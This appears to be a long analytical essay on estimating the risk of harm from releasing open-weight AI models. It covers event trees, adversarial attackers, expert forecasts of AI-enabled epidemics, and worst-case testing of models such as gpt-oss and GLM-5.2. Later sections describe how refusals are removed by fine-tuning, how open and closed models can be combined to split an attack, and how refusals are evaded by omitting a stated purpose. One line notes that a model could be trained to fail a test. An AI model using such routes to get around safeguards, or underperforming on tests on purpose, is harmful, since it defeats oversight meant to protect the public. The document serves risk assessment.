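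The formula is only one part of a broader method. Wisakanto and colleagues start with a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, and search systematically for hazards. They then place the likelihood and severity of each hazard in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because they think more precise figures are unjustified when there are few records. Murray and colleagues think this approach could leave analysts with an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from. The two methods could work well together if analysts used broad bands to decide which risks deserve attention, then built a detailed tree for each of the most serious. The bands don't remove the ambiguity about misuse, though, because 0.3% and 5.8% are more than a factor of ten apart.

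### Routes missing from the tree

A tree includes only the routes that its builders thought of. Leaving one out makes the estimate too low, because an extra route can only help the attacker. The error can be large even if the missing route is unlikely to work, when the known routes are also unlikely to work. In the train example, an unknown route that succeeded in one attempt out of 500 would raise the annual probability before the release from 5.8% to 9.5%.

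Analysts can allow for this with a leak term, the probability that an attack succeeds in a way the tree doesn't include. Murray and colleagues recognise that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. This probably biases their estimate for each scenario downwards, although errors elsewhere could outweigh that bias.

An event tree is more likely to omit routes to harm when the technology is new. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI systems can generate failure paths that standard event diagrams don't capture. Experts told Murray and colleagues that language models might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI-driven worm (a self-spreading program). Nobody can precisely estimate the probability of routes that nobody has imagined, but an analyst can try several values for the leak, the probability assigned to omitted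 routes, and show how much the answer changes. This is more honest than leaving the leak out, which implicitly sets it to zero.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying average pass rates is also a common source of error when attackers differ in skill. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half the attackers are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.9, while the other half are unskilled and pass each with probability 0.1. Then 81% of the skilled attackers (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% of the unskilled (0.1 × 0.1) pass both steps, for an average of 41%. Since half of all attackers pass each step, multiplying the averages would give only 25%.

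The mistake is to use 50% again for the second step. Skilled attackers are more likely to pass the first step, so they make up 90% of the attackers who reach the second, and 82% of all attackers who reach it will pass. The probability of passing both steps is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The error grows with the length of the chain. With four such steps, the true probability is about 33%, but multiplying four halves gives about 6%.

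*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies Murray and colleagues' method to cyberattacks, estimates the probability of each step given success at the previous one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain, because anyone who has passed one step has passed all the steps before it. This works only if the experts estimate each probability for the attackers who got that far, who may be much more capable than the average attacker.

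A more reliable solution is to build a separate tree for each kind of attacker, or to add skill to a Bayesian network as a shared cause. Murray and colleagues similarly specify the type of actor in each scenario. They expect that a higher probability of success would attract more attackers, but they don't model this link.

In the train example, suppose an analyst thinks the release is equally likely to have no effect or to double both the attempts and the second probability. The average number of attempts is 30 a year and the average chance of success is 0.0045, which multiply to 0.135 successes a year. But the two cases produce 0.06 and 0.24 successes a year, which average 0.15. Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer because the extra attempts come in the case where each attempt is more likely to succeed.

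Dependence can even reverse a conclusion. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an invented record of two types of attack:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Weak attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

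Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. In the bottom row, type A looks four times as likely to succeed, but only because the strong attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A. If this pushes the strong attackers towards type B, their attacks will succeed more often than before.

### Attackers who choose their route

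Unlike a reactor pump, an attacker may study the safety report before acting. This was the Council's most basic objection to the DHS assessment, in which experts had predicted how likely terrorists were to choose each target and each agent. The National Academies committee argued that the analysis should produce these probabilities rather than take them as inputs, because terrorists observe defences and react to them. It noted that if scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less effective than they had thought, the probability of terrorists choosing it in the DHS model would stay the same.

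An analyst can easily make the same mistake with an AI model. If tests show that a released model doubles the chance of the second step in the train example, and the analyst changes nothing else, the estimated annual probability rises to 11.3%. The estimate reaches 21.3% only if the analyst also accounts for the additional attackers that better odds will attract.

The committee had a related objection to the exponential formula's steady rate. Any detected attack, even a failed one, would change how both sides behave, and the analysts would have to redo all their estimates. In the train example, defenders would catch attackers at the control systems about once every five or six weeks after the release. They would probably improve their security well before the year ended, so the 21.3% is a forecast of what would happen if nobody reacted.

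The committee recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries with their own goals. In a decision tree, unlike an event tree, the attacker or the defender can choose the branch that serves them best. DHS promised in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the recommendations that were credible and substantiated.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the older approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), arguing that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Brown and Cox quote them as seeing "no fundamental difference" between basing probabilities on current knowledge for terrorism and for natural hazards. This is reasonable up to a point, because people can put a probability on someone else's decision just as they can on a storm.

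Brown and Cox answered that attackers act on their own knowledge, which may be better than the defender's, and that they can learn more before they act. Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong, because attackers may avoid the attack that the defender ranks as most likely if they expect strong defences there.

Their main example involves two possible attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Without defences, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can either protect heavily against one attack, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. In a conventional analysis, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will choose B 60% of the time and otherwise fall back on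 A. Light protection against both then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against B.

The argument is stronger still if the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. The same figures then give these expected deaths:

| Defence | If the attacker chooses A | If the attacker chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 30,000 | 600,000 |
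| Heavy protection against B | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Light protection against both | 60,000 | 120,000 |

A defender who is sure that B is coming will protect heavily against it and expect 60,000 deaths. The attacker will see this and switch to A, raising the toll to 300,000. Light protection against both limits the worst case to 120,000 deaths. In this simple attacker-defender model, the defender moves first, assumes that the attacker will respond in the most damaging way, and chooses the defence with the least bad outcome. Researchers have built more elaborate versions, including a bioterrorism model by Parnell, Smith and Moxley that appears in GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a list of papers from the debate.

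Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work for real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right on both points, but their examples don't show how far wrong a typical estimate is. Ezell's doubt that methods shown on toy examples would work for real problems also applies to any model that has to assume what attackers want and know.

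The dispute matters particularly for open weights, because people who hold a model can test it in private for as long as they like. Brown and Cox's figures show the likely effect. An attacker who can't investigate either option chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can investigate both goes ahead only when at least one will work, which happens 72% of the time. Successful attacks therefore become more common, although Brown and Cox call this the lowest-risk case because the attacker sometimes gives up. The attacker gives up only when both attacks would have failed, so defenders would also see fewer of the failed attempts that might have warned them.

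A worst-case model is useful for planning defences, but it doesn't provide the probability that a release decision needs. Many real attackers keep using methods they know, even when better ones exist. An estimator can calculate the tree both for attackers who keep their current methods and for attackers who always choose the best one. Suppose a second way to stop the trains succeeds in 0.8% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the first, and one attacker in ten has used it so far. With 20 attempts a year, the annual probability that at least one succeeds is 6.8% if attackers keep to their habits and 14.8% if they all switch to the second method. Unless there is good evidence about how quickly attackers change their methods, the estimator should report the whole range.

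## Choosing what the probability is conditioned on

Every probability in an event tree depends on assumptions about the model, the attackers and the defences. In the train example, attackers who got into the network had a 0.3 chance of reaching the control systems without the released model and a 0.6 chance with it, so the analyst conditioned that step on the release. The analyst could instead have conditioned it on the model's score on a hacking test, the attackers' skill or the strength of the railway's defences. These are all conditioning variables, and the choice among them determines which decisions an estimate can inform.

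### Seven candidates and four tests

An ideal conditioning variable would have four properties. The analyst can observe it before the release. Changing it would change the risk of harm. It continues to separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones as models improve. There is evidence for estimating the probability of harm at each of its values.

| Variable | Observable before release? | Causal? | Informative as models improve? | Evidence for the probabilities? |
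|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Yes, and cheaply | Only as a sign of skill | Until most models score near the top | Mostly expert judgement |
| Result of an uplift trial | Yes, but slowly | Closer to the harm, because people use the model | Each result covers only the models in the trial | Mostly expert judgement |
| Form of access | Yes, the developer chooses it | Yes | Yes | Little, and past releases can mislead |
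| Safeguards | Yes, though tests miss some attacks | Yes, until someone removes them | Only with repeated testing | Tests of resistance, with few links to harm |
| Outside defences | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Simulations and some experience |
| Type of attacker | No | Yes | Yes | Records of past attacks |
| Date | Yes | No, it stands for other changes | No | Past trends |

None of the seven conditions passes every test, so an estimate usually needs several. When a developer is deciding whether to publish weights, the estimate must include the form of access. It also needs a measure of capability, because publishing a harmless model adds almost no risk. The type of attacker is useful even though nobody can observe who will download a model, because the analyst can weight the separate trees for each type by how many such attackers seem likely.

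Safeguards are hard to condition on because the term covers so many things. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts them by function. One group, capability limitation, changes a model's training or weights so that it lacks dangerous knowledge. The taxonomy makes no claim about which combination of safeguards works best, because researchers are still learning how to measure resistance to new attacks. For open weights, the estimator should condition on the safeguards that would survive a determined user's modifications, not on those in the official copy.

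Defences outside the model can work whichever model the attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen both the order and the customer. But "with screening" can describe very different situations. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers must screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates the annual net benefit at €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition on research funding and €4.6 billion for a legal requirement. The benefit rises so steeply partly because casual attackers have few ways round near-universal screening.

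An analyst also cannot assume that strict screening already exists. RAND found that the law did not require it across the European Economic Area. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary efforts in the United States without binding enforcement, which political pressure has only recently begun to change. An estimate should therefore state what share of providers screen, and in which countries.

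### Criteria for key risk indicators

Murray and colleagues considered four sources for key risk indicators, the measurements that set the parameters in a risk model. Uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, give the most comprehensive evidence, but they are expensive and their results go out of date when a new model appears. Reports of real incidents are too scarce for statistical analysis and may not describe how a new model will behave. Murray and colleagues therefore used benchmarks, which are cheap and can test many models in the same way.

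They chose benchmarks by three main criteria:

- **The benchmark is unsaturated.** The best models must score well below the maximum, since a test that every model passes can't tell them apart.
- **Other researchers accept it.** Murray and colleagues judged this by citations and by whether influential leaderboards include the test.
- **It is relevant to the risk.** The tasks must correspond to behaviour in the risk scenario, and experts in the field check this independently.

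The first two criteria pull against each other. A benchmark needs time to collect citations, and in that time models get better at it.

Murray and colleagues added three constraints to simplify estimation, which they say later work could relax. They excluded benchmarks in which another AI system grades the answers, because changing the grader would make old scores incomparable with new ones. They preferred a small number of substantial, realistic tasks to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They also required tasks that they could rank by difficulty, assuming that a model able to do a hard task can do all the easier ones.

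The ranking lets them turn a score into a probability. For each parameter in the risk model, they pick the benchmark with the most relevant tasks, then take about five of its tasks, spread from easy to hard. They ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate the parameter for an attacker with full access to that model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts give a step in an attack a 0.12 chance of success if the model gets as far as task 20 in the ranking, and 0.20 if it gets as far as task 30. The estimate for a model that gets as far as task 25 would then be 0.16.

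This has an advantage over a single danger threshold, because the estimate can keep rising with the score. But it relies on a model's different abilities improving together. A model might solve a very hard problem in code-breaking but fail an easier one in network intrusion, so "the hardest task it can solve" would describe its abilities poorly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found a hint of this problem when it compared human experts with language models simulating experts. The humans' risk estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, but the language models' estimates did not always. The models' estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the step in question, which isn't obviously a mistake.

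The human experts may have given smoother answers because Murray and colleagues asked them to infer what broader capabilities a model would have if it could solve every task up to a given difficulty. This is sensible, since no attacker needs to solve a benchmark problem. But the probability then depends on the capabilities the experts infer, which a real model with the same score may not have.

### Observing a release and deciding on one

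Historical records can show how often harm followed when developers published weights, which statisticians write as P(harm | release). A developer deciding whether to publish a particular set of weights needs to know how likely harm is if it publishes them. This is written P(harm | do(release)), where "do" marks an action someone takes rather than a fact someone observes. The two probabilities can differ greatly because developers don't choose what to publish at random.

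Imagine 100 models, of which 80 are mild and 20 are dangerous. Developers test their models and mostly keep the dangerous ones back. All the numbers are invented:

| | Models | Annual chance of serious harm if published | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 0.1% | 72 | 8 |
| Dangerous | 20 | 5% | 2 | 18 |

The 74 published models have an average annual chance of harm of 0.23%. If the developers had published all 100 models, the average would have been 1.08%. For the 26 they held back, it would have been 3.5%, about 15 times the average for the published models. The published average is lower because developers held back riskier models, so a developer that used it to justify publishing one of those 26 would underestimate the risk.

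Developers do select in this way, as Alibaba did when it withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. The record of little harm from open releases therefore comes partly from models that their developers thought were safe to release.

Analysts can correct for this by conditioning on whatever guided the developers' choice. In the example, an analyst who knows which models are dangerous can look at those alone and will get the correct 5%. But only two dangerous models were published, and at 5% a year each they would most likely produce no harm for several years. If the developers relied on private test results that nobody else has seen, outsiders can't make the correction.

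Selection can also work in the other direction. If the developers who test least are the readiest to publish, the record of open releases will look worse than what a careful developer should expect from publishing a similar model. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and I expect the answer to vary by country and year.

The same distinction matters for defences. Governments might make DNA screening compulsory because of a near miss, so screening would tend to appear in unusually dangerous years. Or they might adopt it along with better disease surveillance, and the estimated effect of screening would then include the effect of surveillance. Test scores are the clearest example of the problem. A developer could train a model to fail a particular test without making it less useful to an attacker, and a low score would then no longer indicate low risk.

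### Experts' forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that covered several of these conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

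According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, participants first estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised that estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability. In the six scenarios that the memo charts, AI reaches the capability in the first quarter of 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without any condition, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help troubleshooting virology experiments. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The test seemed a plausible sign of danger because, as the study's co-author Seth Donoughe told TIME, safety experts had long seen troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups.

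The experts had little direct evidence for the 1.5%. In the month the survey began, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described existing studies of the subject as early-stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and openness. The figure is best read as an informed judgement about a test result nobody had yet observed.

FRI also asked about safeguards. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, the median risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when participants assumed two packages of measures together. In the first, the leading models had to be proprietary, with closed weights, and developers added protections against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). In the second, major economies required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. In a scenario where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus,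 the two packages together also brought the risk back close to 0.3%.

For open-weight release, the most important figure would be the effect of closed weights alone, but we can't calculate it from the 0.4%. The capability had added 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the two packages together removed 0.85 of them. Screening could account for nearly all of that reduction or very little of it. If we assume that the packages were equally effective, each removing the same share of whatever risk remained, either one alone would remove about two-thirds of the 0.95 points.

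Even a separate figure for the first package would combine the effects of closed weights and protections against jailbreaking. The two probably depend on each other, since an attacker who can download an equally good open model has little need to jailbreak a closed one, and closed weights do little if anyone can jailbreak the model. The memo's list of key findings makes this combination easy to miss because it mentions the anti-jailbreaking measures and the screening but not the closed weights.

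The scenario also describes a rule for all developers, so it probably overstates what a single company could achieve by keeping its own weights private.

### Checking that the answers fit together

An overall probability and a conditional one constrain each other. If H is the epidemic and C is the condition, then:

*P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)*

The overall risk, P(H), is an average of the risk with condition C and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. The case without C can't contribute a negative amount, so P(C) × P(H | C) can't exceed P(H). With FRI's medians, P(C) can be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%.

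If P(C) were exactly 20%, an epidemic would be impossible without the condition. Few biologists would accept that, because laboratory accidents and attacks can happen without AI. If the risk without the condition is 0.2%, P(C) has to be about 8%, and if it is 0.25%, P(C) has to be 4%. Someone who gave FRI's two median answers therefore implied that AI would probably not pass the test in time.

Most participants did think so. They expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, so their answers could be consistent with each other. But FRI and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched the top team by April 2025. The participants misjudged the speed of AI progress, and the coherence check can't detect that kind of mistake.

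The check works properly only on one person's answers. Group medians can fail it even when every member of the group is consistent, as three invented experts show:

| | Chance that the condition is met | Risk if it is met | Risk if it is not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Second expert | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| Third expert | 30% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.90% |
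| Median | 30% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

The formula holds for each expert's row but not for the row of medians, whose first three figures imply an overall risk of 0.52% rather than 0.30%. The median in each column can come from a different expert, so the bottom row doesn't represent any one expert's opinion.

The same example shows why "a fivefold increase" can be misleading. The median estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, a factor of five. But the condition multiplies the first expert's risk by 1.7, the second's by 6.3 and the third's by 2.1, so the median of the individual increases is only about twofold. FRI's data may or may not contain a similar difference. An analyst could check by calculating each participant's own ratio and then taking the median of those ratios.

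To get one coherent set of numbers for a group, an analyst can average the experts' probabilities that the condition and the epidemic both occur, then divide by their average probability for the condition. For the three experts, this gives 0.53% ÷ 30%, or about 1.8%. Averaging their conditional estimates directly would give 2%, which is too high because it weights all three experts equally. The first expert has the lowest conditional estimate but assigns the condition the highest probability, so that estimate should get the most weight.

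### After o3 passed the test

Once a condition is known to hold, the old average no longer applies. A forecaster who stands by the 1.5% must adopt it as the new overall estimate. TIME reported the study this way, under a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. A forecaster may instead abandon the 1.5%, but needs a better reason than discomfort with the number.

A good reason for this is that people who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 had to imagine it passing by early 2026, which would have surprised them. They may have pictured models that were also much better at planning, guiding a beginner through laboratory work and everything else an attack requires. If so, their forecasts assumed abilities that the test doesn't measure, and o3 could reach the same score without them.

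Suppose an expert puts the annual risk at 2.2% if AI gives amateurs real practical help and 0.2% if it doesn't. Before the test, the expert thinks there is a 5% chance of such help, so the overall risk is 0.3%. The expert also thinks a model that passes the test would have a 65% chance of giving such help, which makes the conditional risk 1.5%. Then a model passes. If the expert still thinks the chance is 65%, the estimate rises to 1.5%. If a closer look at the model lowers that chance to 10%, the estimate rises only to 0.4%. The two estimates differ only because the expert gives different chances that the model provides practical help, since the risks with and without that help are the same in both cases.

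The surprise could also justify a higher figure. Forecasters who were wrong by five years or more about one capability may be wrong about others, and the models of 2028 will probably be much stronger than the one in the question. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. Because o3 crossed the threshold in 2025, the threshold can't distinguish it from stronger models that came later, and the 1.5% doesn't measure how much those models add to the risk.

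A later FRI survey gives some evidence about how forecasters treat the score. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists no earlier than August 2025, months after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. If they had known of o3's result and shared the first group's view of it, their median should have been closer to 1.5%. However, they were a different group, and their answers varied widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more.

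In this second survey, forecasters estimated the risk conditional on the results of a hypothetical uplift trial, which repeated an earlier laboratory trial with 2026 models. If 5% of the novices using AI completed the main tasks, their median estimate of the risk was 0.3%. If 25% did, compared with 5% of those using only the internet, it was 0.7%, and if 50% did, it was 1.3%. A fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate therefore only about doubled the estimated risk, which makes sense if an attack has many other steps.

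The forecasters could also revise their estimates after seeing the result of the original trial, which found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant help. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also found that the estimates had moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so the result may not be the only cause.

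A trial result is easier to interpret than a test score because it shows what people managed to do with a model. It does not account for who will have access to the model, so a developer deciding whether to publish the weights would need separate forecasts of harm with and without publication.

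## Testing what attackers could do with the released weights

Forecasters have to guess how much a model would help an attacker, but tests can measure part of this. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model before using it, so forecasters need to put the retrained model's capability in the event tree. Tests of the model as its developer released it usually don't measure that capability.

Retraining a model can greatly change its test results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of written questions about biological threats on which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then retrained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. An analyst who relied on the first score would have concluded that the model gave no help.

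Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Such figures describe only some of the people who will use the weights:

| Version of the model in the test | Attackers it represents |
|---|---|
| As shipped | People who use the official copy unchanged |
| With refusals removed | People who download a modified copy or make one |
| With refusals removed and extra training in the dangerous subject | Groups with expertise, data and money |

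An estimator can use all three results in a tree with a separate branch for each kind of attacker. An estimator who can run only one test should test an altered model, because copies without refusals are easy to find.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

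Wallace and colleagues tested the model by acting as an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to train one copy of the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on problems from hacking competitions. They also confirmed that they could remove nearly all of a copy's refusals while keeping its general ability.

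They compared the altered copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In biology, the altered copy beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge (know-how that people seldom write down) and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The altered copy was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

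The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered copy scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, and they considered the marginal risk small.

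Two choices of comparison affected that judgement in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous. But in biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what attackers could do after getting past a closed model's safeguards. If many attackers fail to get past them, closed models give attackers less help than the comparison assumes, and the release adds more to what attackers can do than it suggests.

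### What the worst case leaves out

Worst-case testing gives a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the weights, because it finds only what the testers managed to produce. In 2025 the bound was probably fairly tight, since few attackers could match OpenAI's staff and training methods. It becomes less reliable as an estimate over time because the tools used with the weights improve.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. They cite research in which models performed better with more elaborate software that helped them keep track of their work and delegate tasks. Many of the failures in their hacking tests were general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Better software could correct some of these without changing the weights. An attacker with more money than OpenAI assumed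 could also add back the hazardous material that the company had removed from the training data.

Attackers can also get more from a model by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level competition problems. Someone looking for flaws in public code on a private computer could make that many attempts. An attacker inside a live network would probably set off alarms first, so the same test result implies different probabilities of success for finding flaws and for operating inside a network.

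The average success rate alone isn't enough to calculate the effect of repeated attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 20%, and its chance of solving a randomly chosen problem within ten tries is about 50%, because more tries don't help with the half it never solves. Calculating from the average alone would give 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

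OpenAI also tested each model by itself, whereas attackers can combine them. Suppose an attack has one difficult step that looks innocent and one easy step that is plainly harmful. With an altered open model, an attacker has a 30% chance of passing the difficult step and a 90% chance of passing the easy one. With a stronger closed model, the chance is 90% for the difficult step but only 20% for the easy one, because the model refuses to help with it. The attacker's chance of passing both steps is 27% with the open model alone and 18% with the closed model alone. Using the closed model for the difficult step and the open model for the easy one raises it to 81%, so testing the models separately would miss most of the risk.

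The closed model used for comparison, o3, was also soon surpassed. OpenAI had judged o3 below High capability, but by the time of the study it was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. By June 2026, an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had about the same overall capability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). OpenAI's finding of little added risk therefore applies to gpt-oss in August 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for later open models.

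Some developers still rate new models mainly by comparing them with existing ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines a "Limited" cyber risk as one that does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Because that baseline changes with every release, developers should publish the scores with the rating so that others can repeat the comparison against a fixed baseline.

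### Filtering the training data

Most of a provider's safeguards don't apply once the weights are released, but the effects of filtering the training data remain. Anyone who wants the model to have the missing knowledge has to add it back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models with other safeguards in every case but one, and that exception appeared only on multiple-choice questions, not when the model had to complete a text. Fine-tuning on harmless text weakened some of the other safeguards but left the filtered models' performance on the dangerous subject unchanged. Filtering combined with other safeguards gave stronger protection than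 filtering alone.

These attacks were larger than any that O'Brien and colleagues found in comparable earlier work. But 300 million tokens is a modest amount of training for the attacker OpenAI imagined, who could spend millions of dollars. The experiments show that restoring the knowledge takes substantial effort, but a well-funded group might still succeed.

OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It roughly halved the text in several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because halving general biology text leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the dangerous material itself. OpenAI also filtered out hazardous material, but the comparison with o4-mini doesn't isolate the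 effect of that filter.

Filtering is also less effective when a model can look things up. Wallace and colleagues found that their altered model's gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and from web browsing. Filtering therefore protects most when the knowledge it removes is hard to find elsewhere.

An estimator can treat filtering as a safeguard that may fail after release. Once one capable group restores the filtered knowledge and shares the result, everyone else can use it. If this has a 30% chance of happening each year, the probability that it happens within three years is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Filtering could therefore lower the estimated probability of harm in the first year considerably, but it should lower a ten-year estimate much less.

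### Independent tests of open models in 2026

Outside testers examined several leading open models in 2026, mainly for hacking ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers with ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. The model scored 21%, compared with 57% for Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 later the same month. It scored 32%, and they reported 24% for GLM-5.2. The two figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that a difference of a few points between models may mean little.

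UK AISI and CAISI also used a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar weakness in long attacks. GLM-5.2 showed strong technical skill on short tasks but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, often stalling after an early success. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3, a newer model, was substantially more reliable on long tasks but had no verified success in open-ended research on real software.

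Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long attack. In a 32-step attack, a model with a 0.93 probability of passing each step would succeed about one time in ten, and a model with a 0.987 probability would succeed about two times in three. These rates are close to the results for Kimi K3 and the best closed models, respectively. The calculation is rough because real models tend to get stuck at particular steps, but it shows why an estimator shouldn't assume that a small improvement on short tasks will produce an equally small rise in completed attacks.

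GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, came much closer to the closed models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference of six could easily be due to chance. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computer time, at a cost of $20.40.

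Testers got different results on GLM-5.2's safeguards because they worded their requests differently. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, found that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without stating one. An attacker can leave out the purpose, so the refusals probably reduce the chance of a successful attack very little.

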